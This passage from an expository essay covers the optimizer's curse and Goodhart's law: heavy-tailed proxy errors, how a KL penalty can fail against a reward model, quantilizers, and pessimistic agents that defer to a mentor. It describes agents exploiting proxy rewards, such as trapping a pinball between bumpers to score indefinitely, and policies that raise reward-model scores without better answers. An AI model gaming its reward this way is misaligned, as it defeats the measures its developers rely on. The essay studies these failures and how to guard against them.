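| 5 | 39% | 1.53 | 1.67 |
| 6 | 91% | 0.34 | 2.01 |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 0.08 | 2.68 |

The correct posterior mean peaks at about 1.9, for a score of about 4.3, and then falls sharply. Someone using it would choose an action that scored 4 over one that scored 6, while the analyst with the normal model would choose the 6. At very high scores the correct posterior mean rises again, but only by about 0.01 per point, so an action would need a score of nearly 190 to match one that scored 4.

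With ten candidates the normal model does little harm, because there is a 90% chance that none of the measurements is faulty. The highest-scoring action is worth about 1.0 on average. With a hundred candidates it is worth about 1.3, but with a thousand it is worth only about 0.2, because about ten of the measurements are faulty and the top score is typically around 15. A decision maker with the correct error model would do much better, because a thousand candidates almost always include one that scores between 3.6 and 4.8, where the posterior mean is above 1.7.

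Errors like these are easy to miss when checking a proxy. An analyst who compares 100 scores with the true values has a 37% chance of seeing no faulty measurement. In that case, the analyst would conclude that the error variance is about 1 and halve every score.

### Extreme success as a sign of unreliability

The score of 6 is a bad sign because it is evidence about the measurement as well as the action. If the decision maker could tell which measurements were faulty, a higher score would always be better news within each group, ordinary or faulty.

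Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu argued in 2012 that extreme performance by people and firms can indicate unreliability, so the top performers need not be the most able. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) treats their model as the strong version of the case against learning from success. In the model, exceptional success tends to occur where early results strongly reinforce themselves. Early luck can overwhelm merit in those settings, so exceptional success can be a sign of lower merit.

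Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, simulated prolonged selection among 50 firms. Each firm had a skill of 0 or 1, with equal probability, and its performance was its skill plus a luck term that it kept for life. In every period, new firms replaced the worst-performing 10%. When luck was normal, the share of skilled firms kept rising. When luck followed a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which produces far more extreme values, the share rose at first and then fell back nearly to its starting 50%. Firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

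If luck is normally distributed with variance 1, a performance of 3 implies a 92% chance that the firm is skilled, and a performance of 10 makes it practically certain. If luck follows the t-distribution, the chance peaks at 72% at a performance of about 1.6, then falls to 55% at 10 and 50.5% at 100. A firm needs a huge stroke of luck to reach 100 whether its skill is 0 or 1, so the performance barely distinguishes the two. Surviving for a long time requires an extreme performance, so long survival is also weak evidence of skill when luck follows the t-distribution.

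The decline disappeared when Denrell and colleagues gave every firm new luck in each period. The share of skilled firms then rose steadily even with the t-distribution, because firms had to pass many separate tests to survive instead of one test many times. But the decline didn't require completely fixed luck, since it also occurred when luck accumulated from period to period and selection was strong enough. For someone ranking actions, this is a reason to measure the leading candidates again in a way that doesn't repeat the original error.

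High scores deserve even less trust if the candidates can influence their own errors. In *Too Good To Be True?*, Espinosa and Ray (2022) study an agent who wants to keep a job and can change the amount of noise in a signal of their ability. In equilibrium, the employer is suspicious of extreme signals, whether high or low, and keeps the agent only if the signal falls in between.

### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

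Developers who train a language model to score well on a reward model usually penalize it for moving away from the base policy. They measure the distance by the KL divergence. For each answer, this takes the logarithm of how many times likelier the new policy is to give it than the base policy, and then averages over the answers that the new policy gives. The KL divergence is zero if the two policies are identical. Training then maximizes

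average score − β × KL divergence

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that the reward model is fairly accurate for answers like those of the base policy, so staying close to it limits the damage from errors.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can fail completely if errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed here if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. They show that when scores under the base policy have such a distribution, there are policies with arbitrarily high average scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

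The proof constructs this policy by making very high scores slightly more common. Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³ under the base policy, so a score above 10,000 has a chance of one in a trillion. The new policy raises that chance to one in a thousand and otherwise behaves almost as before. Its average score rises by at least 10. The KL divergence is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of how much it has grown:

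0.001 × ln(1,000,000,000) ≈ 0.02

If the chance of exceeding x were e^(−x) instead, the same change would require a KL divergence of about 10. In the heavy-tailed case, rarer but higher scores can raise the average as much with even less divergence. A one-in-100,000 chance of a score above a million also raises the average by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003.

Meanwhile, the true value hardly changes. If it is normal with standard deviation 1 under the base policy, a KL divergence of d can move its average by at most √(2d), which is 0.2 when d is 0.02. Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this for any light-tailed true value. A developer could therefore see the score rise enormously while the policy barely moves from the base policy, even though the answers are no better than before. The result holds however the errors relate to the true values.

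Kwa and colleagues also have a positive result under stronger assumptions. If the true value and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then gradually relaxing the penalty raises the average true value without limit. They find a similar contrast for a decision maker who picks at random among actions that score above a threshold, again assuming that the error is independent of the true value. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to where it would be with no selection. If the error's tail falls fast enough, raising the threshold eventually gives arbitrarily high true values.

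These theorems describe what eventually happens as the score increases, which may not apply to any score the decision maker will ever see. In the example with 1% faulty measurements, the errors are technically light-tailed because they are a mixture of two normal distributions. The average true value does eventually rise without limit as the score increases, but it doesn't recover from its collapse until scores are near 190.

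It also matters that the error is independent of the true value, and averaging zero at every true value isn't enough. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true values are normal with variance 1, and the error has variance 4 when the true value lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. An action has about a one in a billion chance of scoring 6 or more because it is really worth that much, and about a one in 800 chance of doing so because it is mediocre but has a large error. As selection gets stronger, the average true value of the selected actions approaches 1, rather than 0 as the paper states, because selection favours the top of the range even among mediocre actions. It never grows beyond 1.

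Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized. Scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model looked approximately normal. The small model's scores for random text did too, but the medium-sized model's were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring text found nothing dangerous. A policy that used the best text from the search 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of about 13. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, but the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible texts.

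If that is right, heavy tails don't explain why other researchers have seen true quality fall as they optimized harder against small reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the likely cause is dependence between error and true quality, since answers with large errors may have features that make them worse. Capping the score would rule out the heavy-tailed failure, but it can introduce a new error if the true value is heavy-tailed. For example, a trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses.

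Their theorems show that bad policies with high scores and a low KL divergence exist, not that training will find them. Training could instead settle on a policy with a high KL divergence and better answers. Even so, a low KL divergence is not evidence that the reward model's errors are under control.

### Whether Bayesian reasoning is enough

The correct error model handled the faulty measurements without any extra caution, which might suggest that the remedy is always a better prior. AI alignment researchers have debated this in discussions of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Stuart Armstrong proposed that an AI system should maximize expected value over a probability distribution of what people might value, instead of pursuing one fixed objective. He argued that the problem disappears if the distribution reflects all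 the relevant uncertainty.

Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, disagreed and withdrew an earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning removes at least the ordinary optimizer's curse. Realizability, a weaker assumption than a correct prior, is the assumption that at least one of the hypotheses under consideration is true. Demski doubts even that, because the world is far more complicated than any distribution a decision maker inside it can write down. If the true hypothesis is missing, a decision maker can keep updating on evidence and still be wrong in the same direction every time.

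After seeing a million past scores with their true values, the analyst who assumed normal errors will be almost certain that the error variance is 1.99 and that the correct shrinkage factor is about a third. The analyst will still forecast 2.0 for an action that scores 6, although such actions are worth 0.34 on average. No amount of evidence will correct the forecast, because the analyst's hypotheses didn't include a mixture of ordinary and faulty measurements.

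Demski thinks that calibration addresses the curse better than Bayesian updating does. A calibrated forecaster compares past forecasts with what happened and removes any consistent gap between them, even if the true hypothesis is not among those considered. A calibrated analyst would notice that actions with a forecast of 2.0 were really worth 0.34. However, only about one measurement in 2,600 gives a score between 5.5 and 6.5, so noticing the gap could take thousands of past cases. Demski acknowledges that extreme values the forecaster has rarely met remain a concern.

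Demski also argues that a weighted average of imperfect proxies is itself an imperfect proxy. It may be a better one and withstand more optimization pressure before it fails, but Demski sees no reason to expect a difference in kind. Averaging doesn't necessarily protect the correct objective even when it is among those averaged. Suppose the correct objective has a weight of 40% and every objective scores plans from −10 to 10. A plan that scores −10 on the correct objective and 10 on all the others has an expected value of 2, so it beats doing nothing, which scores 0. The correct objective needs a weight above one half to rule out such a plan.

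Armstrong replied in the comments with three points:

- The true objective can be on the list by definition if a fixed procedure constructs people's values from observations of them, provided that the list is large enough to contain whatever the procedure produces.
- Nobody has to foresee every problem in advance. It is enough to define something that will recognize a problem when it arises.
- The one-half threshold applies only if value is roughly proportional to resources. If losing any key ingredient of value is disastrous, the expected-value calculation will avoid losing it.

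For example, suppose 100 units of resources can go to two goods, with a 60% chance that only the first matters and a 40% chance that only the second does. If value is proportional to resources, maximizing expected value gives all 100 units to the first good. If value is the logarithm of resources, so that having nothing is infinitely bad, it gives 60 units to the first good and 40 to the second. The calculation protects the second good only because the decision maker knew that losses were steep and put this into the model.

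Demski accepted that further assumptions of this kind could help but was reluctant to make them about resources. Plausible objectives might agree with one another without such assumptions, because they are all attempts to generalize from the same data, but Demski didn't think this was quite enough. Demski also preferred methods that work without a true hypothesis, since people may not have a precise set of values to discover. The two agreed that better modelling of uncertainty reduces the problem, but neither showed that it eliminates it. Demski also suggested limiting how hard the system optimizes according to how much information it has, as some pessimistic rules do.

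### Priors for things nobody has measured

Demski's objection applies even to someone with plenty of data, but many decision makers have almost none. Christian Smith, a former research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised this more practical objection in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), an essay on the website Coverage Critic. Smith accepts that shrinkage may work very well for an organization with many past forecasts and precise measurements of how they turned out. But most charitable programmes have no such record, and some causes are entirely new.

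People then have to invent a prior. The essay describes trying to estimate the chance that somebody will develop a working emulation of a human brain within a lifetime. One in 10,000 seems reasonable, then one in 100, then one in 1,000 as a compromise. Christian Smith calls such figures "hazy probabilities", and they can determine the decision. If a project would be worth a million units on success, those three probabilities make it worth 100, 10,000 or 1,000, so an alternative worth a reliable 2,000 could be much better or much worse.

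GiveWell's case for treating children for parasitic worms shows how an ordinary estimate can be hazy. According to the essay, the case depends on follow-ups to a single study, which found large income gains years later. The children in that study had much heavier infections than is typical today, and the gains were hard to explain by any health improvement the researchers had recorded. Anyone applying the result to a current programme must choose numbers to account for both problems with little evidence.

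Christian Smith is dissatisfied with two common ways of choosing a prior. One is to treat all possibilities as equally likely. This works for finding a friend who is one block away in an unknown direction, but it works badly for someone who has evidence about one dose of a vitamin and wants to predict the effect of tripling it. That person would do better to ask an expert. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, suggested the other way, relying on an intuitive prior that draws on more information than anyone could write down. Smith agrees that intuitions deserve weight but thinks it misleading to call this a Bayesian adjustment, because the name suggests a general mathematical method for critical thinking, and none exists.

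The usual answer is that a decision maker has to act anyway. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted in the essay, argued that all uncertainty must end up as a probability before anyone can act on it. Christian Smith denies this, and people clearly make choices without stating probabilities. But any choice between a gamble and a sure thing implies a judgement about whether the gamble's chances are good enough, and leaving out the number can hide that judgement.

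The Bayesian framework can also describe a hazy probability. Two people can both put the chance of something at 2%, one after thousands of observations and the other after a moment's thought, and new evidence should move the second person's estimate much further. This difference matters when deciding whether to gather more evidence, but the second person can't use it to judge whether 2% was a sensible place to start.

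Christian Smith recommends learning more about the subject, funding projects whose results will soon be visible, and favouring options that look good under several different models, but offers no formula to replace shrinkage. Smith's example of an option that looks good under several models is insecticide-treated bed nets. Randomized trials, national malaria figures and separate evidence about each step from insecticide to fewer bites all support them.

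That advice is sensible, but it doesn't escape the optimizer's curse. Suppose someone uses five independent models to judge a thousand worthless options, and each model has a 10% chance of wrongly approving any given option. Three or more models will approve about nine of the options. The decision maker will overrate those nine without some expectation of how many options are good, and that expectation is itself a prior. In practice the models would probably share some assumptions, so even more worthless options would get through.

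A theorem that Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961 answers part of Christian Smith's objection because it needs no prior. It applies to three or more estimates, and it requires independent normal errors of the same known variance. Under those conditions, shrinking all the estimates by an amount calculated from the data reduces the total squared error on average, whatever the true values are. Some people in the debate about Goodhart's law cite this theorem, along with Smith and Winkler, to argue that the worry is misplaced because statisticians solved the problem decades ago. But the theorem covers the total error over all the actions, not the error for the one that ranks highest.

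The same people recommend subtracting several standard deviations from each estimate, with five as a rule of thumb, to allow for uncertainty about the model. With the faulty measurements, an analyst who assumed normal errors would subtract five times 1.41, or about 7, from every score. Subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the top candidate of a thousand would still almost certainly have a faulty measurement.

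## Choosing a deliberately pessimistic rule

To change which action is chosen, a pessimistic rule can subtract more from some actions' scores than from others', judge each action by the least favourable of several models, or limit how strongly selection favours the actions the proxy ranks highest. Each approach gives up some expected value when the decision maker's model is correct, in exchange for a guarantee that can hold when the model is wrong.

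### Ranking by a lower bound

Choosing the action with the highest V_i − λσ_i requires only the estimates, their standard errors and a value for λ. It doesn't need a prior.

Suppose every estimate lies within λσ_i of the truth. Let w be the chosen action and j any alternative.

- The estimate for w is at most λσ_w too high, so μ_w ≥ V_w − λσ_w.
- Since w has the highest lower bound, V_w − λσ_w ≥ V_j − λσ_j.
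- The estimate for j is at most λσ_j too low, so V_j − λσ_j ≥ μ_j − 2λσ_j.

The chosen action is therefore worth at least its own lower bound, and at least μ_j − 2λσ_j for every alternative j. If b is the best action, regret is at most 2λσ_b. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) give this proof in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* and believe it was already folklore.

The pessimistic rule's bound on regret doesn't depend on how uncertain the winner's estimate is. If the decision maker ranks by raw estimates instead, the same reasoning gives only μ_w ≥ μ_b − λσ_b − λσ_w, and σ_w can be very large because raw rankings favour noisy estimates.

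*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, illustrates this with records in which all but one of the observations are of the better of two actions. Suppose the better action succeeds 60% of the time, the worse one succeeds 50% of the time, and there are 1,000 observations. Half the time, the single trial of the worse action succeeds, so its estimated success rate is 100% and it ranks first. Collecting more data on the better action wouldn't help. With λ = 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for one trial, the lower bounds are about 57% for the better action and 0 for the worse one, so the rule chooses the better action.

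The company with three website changes measured gains of 6%, 4% and 3% for A, B and C, with standard errors of 4, 2 and 1 percentage points. Change A has the highest lower bound for any λ below 1, and change C does for any λ above 1. At λ = 2 the lower bounds are −2%, 0% and 1%, so the company launches C. If the errors are normal and independent, there is an 87% chance that all three estimates lie within two standard errors of the truth. In that case C gains at least 1%, but A could gain as much as 14%, so the company might be giving up as much as 13 percentage points. The guarantee on the value of the chosen action is strong, but it limits regret only weakly because the test of A was so noisy.

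A lower bound like this is useful to anyone who has to promise a result. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (2025) proposes a rule that chooses a policy and reports a lower confidence bound on its value. According to the survey *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), the rule sets the penalty so that the bound holds with a chosen probability, then picks the policy with the highest bound.

Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, consider methods that recommend an action together with an upper limit on its loss that holds with a given probability. They prove that a decision maker who wants such a guarantee can always do at least as well by taking some confidence set and choosing the action whose worst loss within that set is smallest.

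### When a lower bound chooses badly

The lower-bound rule works well if somebody has already measured a good action many times. The textbook describes it as trusting the preferences in the data. If the people who produced the data often took good actions, the rule tends to choose one of those actions.

If nobody has tried the best action, the rule never chooses it. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) uses this case to show that regret can be as large as the scale of rewards allows. The paper also gives an example with repeated decisions, where one action is known to be worth exactly 0.5 and another is better but has had unlucky results so far. The rule chooses the known action, which yields no new data about the other, so the choice stays the same every time after that.

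Xiao and colleagues compared the pessimistic rule with ranking by the raw average and with an optimistic rule that adds the margin instead of subtracting it. All three have nearly the same worst-case regret, which depends mainly on how many measurements the least-tested action has. The optimistic rule does best when every bad action has many measurements and the good ones have few. No rule is close to the best possible in every situation.

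They did find two reasons to prefer pessimism. One is that the pessimistic rule needs only a single good, well-measured action, while the optimistic rule needs all the bad actions to be well measured. When a random five of ten actions have very many measurements and the others have one each, the pessimistic rule has the lower regret bound in at least 99.6% of cases. In simulations of actual regret, the pessimistic rule also did best in nearly all the cases they sampled as the number of actions grew.

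The other reason is that the rule's regret is small whenever the best action's value is easy to estimate. Xiao and colleagues prove that if regret is judged relative to that difficulty, the pessimistic rule is nearly optimal and the other rules can be arbitrarily worse. This justifies pessimism only if one accepts that way of judging regret.

### The worst case over several priors

Someone who can't settle on one prior can keep several, calculate each action's posterior mean under every prior, and choose the action whose lowest posterior mean is highest. Gilboa and Schmeidler showed in 1989 that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, including an aversion to uncertainty, will choose this way.

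Suppose a funder is comparing a health programme that scored 10, an education programme that scored 9, and cash transfers known to be worth 6. One adviser thinks health programmes average 6 and education programmes 0, and another thinks the reverse. The shrinkage factor for both programmes is 0.5, so each posterior mean is halfway between the programme's score and its prior mean.

| Action | First adviser's prior | Second adviser's prior | Lowest |
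|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 8.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Education | 4.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Cash | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The worst-case rule chooses cash, although each adviser would choose something else. If either adviser's prior is correct, cash is worth at least 6 on average.

The funder can be less pessimistic by using a smaller set. For example, after seeing the scores, the funder might allow the first adviser's prior a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 instead of anything from 0 to 1.

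| Weight on the first adviser's prior | Health, worst case | Education, worst case | Cash | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.5 | 6.50 | 6.00 | 6.00 | Health |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 6.20 | 5.70 | 6.00 | Health |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 5.75 | 5.25 | 6.00 | Cash |
| 0 to 1 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 6.00 | Cash |

If the set contains a single weight, the rule is ordinary expected value. The choice changes once the set is wider than the range from one third to two thirds. The width of the set controls how pessimistic the rule is, as λ does, but it affects only the actions the advisers disagree about.

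If the priors differ only in their spread, planning for the worst case may be the same as shrinking with one of them. In the charity example, the prior mean is 0 and both estimates are positive, so the narrower prior gives the lower posterior mean for both programmes, and the pessimistic rule gives the same result as shrinking with that prior.

The set can also contain different models of the errors. An analyst who measured the overall error variance correctly, but wasn't sure whether 1% of measurements were faulty, could calculate posterior means under both models. An action that scored 6 would have a posterior mean of 2.01 if the errors were normal and 0.34 if 1% of measurements were faulty. For an action that scored 4, the posterior means would be 1.34 and 1.87. The worst cases are 0.34 and 1.34, so the analyst would choose the action that scored 4. The rule can protect against faulty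 measurements only if the analyst thinks to include a model of them in the set.

### Planning for the worst credible model

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies the same idea to an agent that plans over a long period. The agent starts with many world-models, each predicting the observations and rewards that would follow any sequence of actions, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. Before acting, it selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a set threshold. It then follows the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest.

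Suppose three models have probabilities of 60%, 25% and 12%, and others share the remaining 3%. Plan X has expected rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 under the three models, and plan Y has 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. If the required coverage is 80%, the agent considers only the two most probable models and chooses X, whose worst case is 0.8, compared with 0.6 for Y. If the required coverage is 95%, it considers all three and chooses Y, because X's worst case is now 0.1, compared with 0.5 for Y.

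Since such an agent avoids anything new, Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, possibly a person, who chooses actions on request. At each step, the agent randomly picks a world-model and a model of the mentor according to their current probabilities, and uses them to calculate how well the mentor would do. It defers to the mentor if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance it defers falls toward zero.

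The main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For each such event, the collection contains a copy of the true model that differs only in that reward is zero forever after the event. The two models make the same predictions until the event happens, so all evidence up to then fits both equally well. If the coverage is high enough to include the copy, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will then choose another plan or ask the mentor.

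Let p be the prior probability of the true model and r the prior probability of the copy as a fraction of p. The chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time without the mentor is at most

(1 − coverage)/(r × p)

If p is 1% and r is 0.1, keeping this chance below 1% requires 99.999% coverage. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the mentor could raise p considerably and so reduce the coverage needed.

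The main advantage is that nobody has to describe the event in advance. The designers only need to know roughly how much computation it would take to recognize the event, so that the collection includes a suitable copy. But the argument applies equally to good events, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid an unprecedented disaster will probably avoid an unprecedented cure too. The agent can still improve on the mentor in familiar ways. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions and one gives twice the reward, the agent will take the better action more than half the time.

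The proof assumes that the true model is in the collection, which Demski doubted in the debate about Goodhart's law. Cohen and Hutter say that a very broad collection, such as all computable models, makes the assumption harmless, but no real computer could run the agent on a collection that large. They offer the agent as an ideal for practical methods to approximate. They also cite earlier experiments by Gaskett, in which planning for the very worst outcome did more harm than good.

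### Limiting the selection itself

The rules so far lower the estimates and then choose the action with the highest one. Another approach keeps the proxy's ranking but doesn't always take the top action. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the quantilizer in 2015. It uses the proxy to rank the actions in a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, and draws one at random from the top fraction q. If q is 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0, it becomes an ordinary maximizer.

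The guarantee holds because drawing only from the top fraction q multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm, so it can rise by at most the same factor. If people cause a disaster with probability 0.0001, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes it with probability at most 0.01. This is true even if the proxy ranks every disastrous action highest, in which case a maximizer would be certain to choose one. At q = 0.0001 the limit is 1, so the guarantee gives no protection.

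Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's results in a form that helps to choose q. Suppose the proxy never underrates an action and overrates those in the base distribution by at most h on average. Then a quantilizer's average true value is at least

average score of the top fraction q − h/q

Taylor proved that no other rule with the same limit on how much it can multiply probabilities has a better guarantee. The next table applies the formula to scores that are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the base distribution.

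| q | Average score | Guaranteed value if h = 0.01 | Guaranteed value if h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.03 | 2.27 | 1.93 | −1.07 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.67 | −7.33 |

Among these values of q, 0.2 is best if h is 0.1, and 0.03 is best if h is 0.01. A more accurate proxy justifies stronger selection. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski gives this property as a reason to take quantilizers seriously, and thinks any solution to Goodhart's law should account for it.

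The guarantee depends on the proxy not underrating actions too much. Suppose it underrates half the actions in the base distribution by 100 and overrates the other half by 100. The errors average zero, so h is zero. But if the overrated actions rank higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses only actions overrated by 100. Carey shows that if the proxy can underrate actions without limit, only imitating the base distribution gives any guarantee.

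Carey tested quantilizers on three computer games in which an agent could exploit the proxy reward. In the pinball game, for example, an agent could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained to maximize the proxy scored high on it but did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers did better than them in all three games. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation in only one game, a hopping task with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two. The pinball game was the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey's quantilizers were approximations trained on recorded human play, so the results don't test the theorem itself.

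A quantilizer can also select too strongly without any warning. In the example with 1% faulty measurements, the top 10% of actions have an average true value of 1.20 and the top 1% average 1.30, but the top 0.1% (q = 0.001) average only 0.17. The limit on harm still holds at that level, but most of the benefit is lost.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, lists other weaknesses. A quantilizer depends heavily on its base distribution and behaves poorly over repeated decisions. For example, suppose a disaster requires three particular steps, and a person would take each of them one time in 100, causing the disaster once in a million attempts. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately with q = 0.01 could take all three with certainty. If it chose once among complete plans, it would cause the disaster at most once in 10,000 attempts. How to train a quantilizer is also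 an open problem, according to a writer who had proposed a form of risk-averse AI and was replying to a reader of a newsletter by Forethought, a research organisation.

### Distance penalties as protection against an adversary

Developers more often limit selection by penalizing distance from the base policy, as the KL penalty does. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that such a penalty is also a worst-case rule. It gives the same result as assuming that an adversary will tamper with the scores, within certain limits, after seeing the policy.

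Let π(a) be the probability that the new policy gives answer a, and π₀(a) the probability that the base policy does. The adversary subtracts an amount Δ(a) from each score and may choose any amounts for which the average of exp(Δ/β) over the base policy's answers is at most 1. Here β is the strength of the penalty. The most damaging choice is

Δ(a) = β × ln(π(a)/π₀(a))

This Δ satisfies the limit exactly, because exp(Δ/β) equals π/π₀, which averages 1 over the base policy's answers. By definition, Δ averages β times the KL divergence over the new policy's answers.

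To see that no permitted choice does more damage, take the average of Δ/β − ln(π/π₀) over the new policy. The logarithm curves downward, so this average is at most the logarithm of the average of exp(Δ/β) × π₀/π. That last average equals the average of exp(Δ/β) over the base policy, which is at most 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. Therefore

average score − β × KL divergence = average score after the worst permitted subtraction

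Suppose two answers score 2.2 and 0, the base policy gives each half the time, and β is 1. The best policy under the penalty gives the higher-scoring answer 90% of the time. The adversary's best response lowers that answer's score by 0.59 and raises the other's by 1.61, which leaves both at about 1.61. The policy's average score of 1.98 minus the KL divergence of 0.37 is also 1.61. The policy hedges by keeping some probability on the lower-scoring answer in case the proxy ranks the two in the wrong order.

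The adversary's limits also explain why a KL penalty fails when errors are heavy-tailed. If the average of exp(error/β) for the proxy's real errors under the base policy is above 1 but finite, the guarantee still holds after subtracting β times the logarithm of that average. But for heavy-tailed errors the average is infinite for every β, so there is no guarantee. Kwa and colleagues' theorem describes what can go wrong in that case.

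A quantilizer directly limits how much more likely any outcome can become. In the earlier example of such a failure, the new policy made scores above 10,000 a billion times more likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could make them at most 100 times more likely. Penalties on other distances, such as the chi-squared divergence, correspond to adversaries with different limits.

### What pessimism costs when the posterior is correct

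The main objection to all these rules is that if the decision maker's posterior is correct, no rule does better on average than choosing the action with the highest posterior mean, so pessimism can lower the average value but not raise it.

Suppose a safe action is worth exactly 1.0 and a risky one has a posterior mean of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1. With λ = 1, the risky action's lower bound is 0.5, so the pessimist takes the safe action and gives up 0.5 on average. Any λ above 0.5 leads to the same choice.

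Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, extend this objection beyond averages to the regret that a decision maker can be, say, 90% sure of not exceeding. In their example, one action is worth exactly 0, and the others are uncertain but have higher posterior means, just too low for the pessimistic rule to choose them. If λ is large enough, the pessimistic rule has higher regret than choosing the highest posterior mean, because an uncertain action it rejects may turn out to be very good. The difference grows without limit as the uncertainty grows. In their simulations, they found no λ with which one version of the rule beat choosing the highest posterior mean. They agree that subtracting a margin is right for someone who wants to maximize the value they can be confident of getting, rather than keep regret low.

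Their simulations used a correct prior. If the prior overrates the risky action, the pessimist does better once that action's average true value is below 1.0, meaning its posterior mean of 1.5 is more than 0.5 too high.

A modest mistake in the prior is enough to cause that. Suppose the posterior mean of 1.5 came from a score of 3, a prior mean of 0 and a shrinkage factor of 0.5. For the posterior standard deviation to be 1, the error variance and the assumed variance of true values must both be 2, so the decision maker assumed that true values have a standard deviation of about 1.41. If it is actually 1, the correct shrinkage factor is one third and the risky action is worth 1.0 on average, which makes the two choices equally good. The pessimistic choice is therefore better if the decision maker overestimated the standard deviation by more than about 40%.

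Whether pessimism helps also depends on how often such forecasts are far too high. If a quarter of them are too high by more than 2 and the rest are correct, the pessimist does better on average.

### Whether pessimism belongs in the prior

A Bayesian can reply that this calculation supports using a better prior rather than a pessimistic rule. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the forecast is 3 too high should lower it from 1.5 to 0.75. The safe action then has the higher expected value, and λ is unnecessary. This approach also lowers only the suspect forecasts, whereas a λ that applies to every action penalizes uncertainty in sound forecasts as much as likely mistakes.

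The reply is right whenever the decision maker can say what might be wrong and how likely it is. Demski accepts that maximizing expected value is best if the stated probabilities are objectively correct or exactly match the decision maker's beliefs. But the probabilities in a real calculation are usually neither, and we hope only that they are good enough. Spreading them widely doesn't ensure this, as the example of the gambler and the new coins showed.

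Sometimes a funder can't build the pessimism into the prior in advance. In the funder's example, tossing a coin between the health and education programmes has an expected value of 6.25 under either adviser's prior, which beats the 6 from cash. An ordinary Bayesian would be indifferent between the two programmes, and so willing to toss the coin, if they gave the first adviser's prior a weight of exactly 5/12. But that weight depends on the scores and the options on offer. If the health programme had scored 11 instead of 10, the weight would have to be a third. A funder who wants the best guarantee therefore acts as if the prior depended on which options were available, which isn't how people form beliefs about the world.

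Demski gives another reason not to always choose the single best action. If something in the environment exploits the decision maker's choices, game theory often favours choosing at random, as a quantilizer does. A Bayesian can model such an opponent, but averaging over possible objectives doesn't by itself account for one.

### Limiting the largest regret

Minimizing the worst-case regret is a compromise that protects against a wrong model, as pessimistic rules do, but also counts a missed opportunity as a loss. Suppose the safe action is worth 1.0 and the risky action, with an estimate of 1.5, could be worth anything from 0.5 to 2.5. The largest possible regret is 0.5 for choosing the risky action and 1.5 for choosing the safe one. Minimizing the largest regret therefore favours the risky action, while the lower-bound rule with λ = 1 favours the safe one. If the plausible range were −1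 to 2, the largest regrets would be 2 and 1, and minimizing regret would favour the safe action.

Ishihara and Kurisu (2024), in *Shrinkage Methods for Treatment Choice*, use this criterion to set a shrinkage factor. They consider a decision maker who must choose which groups of people to treat after an experiment has estimated the treatment's effect on each group. Each group's own estimate is noisy, but treating everyone or no one according to the average estimate ignores real differences between groups. The paper's rule shrinks each group's estimate toward the average and treats the group if the result is positive.

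The shrinkage factor k doesn't come from a full prior. The decision maker only has to state κ, the furthest that any group's true effect could be from the average effect. Reducing k lowers the noise in the shrunken estimate but can introduce a bias of up to (1 − k)κ. If s is the standard error of the shrunken estimate, a group's regret is at most

s × η((1 − k)κ/s)

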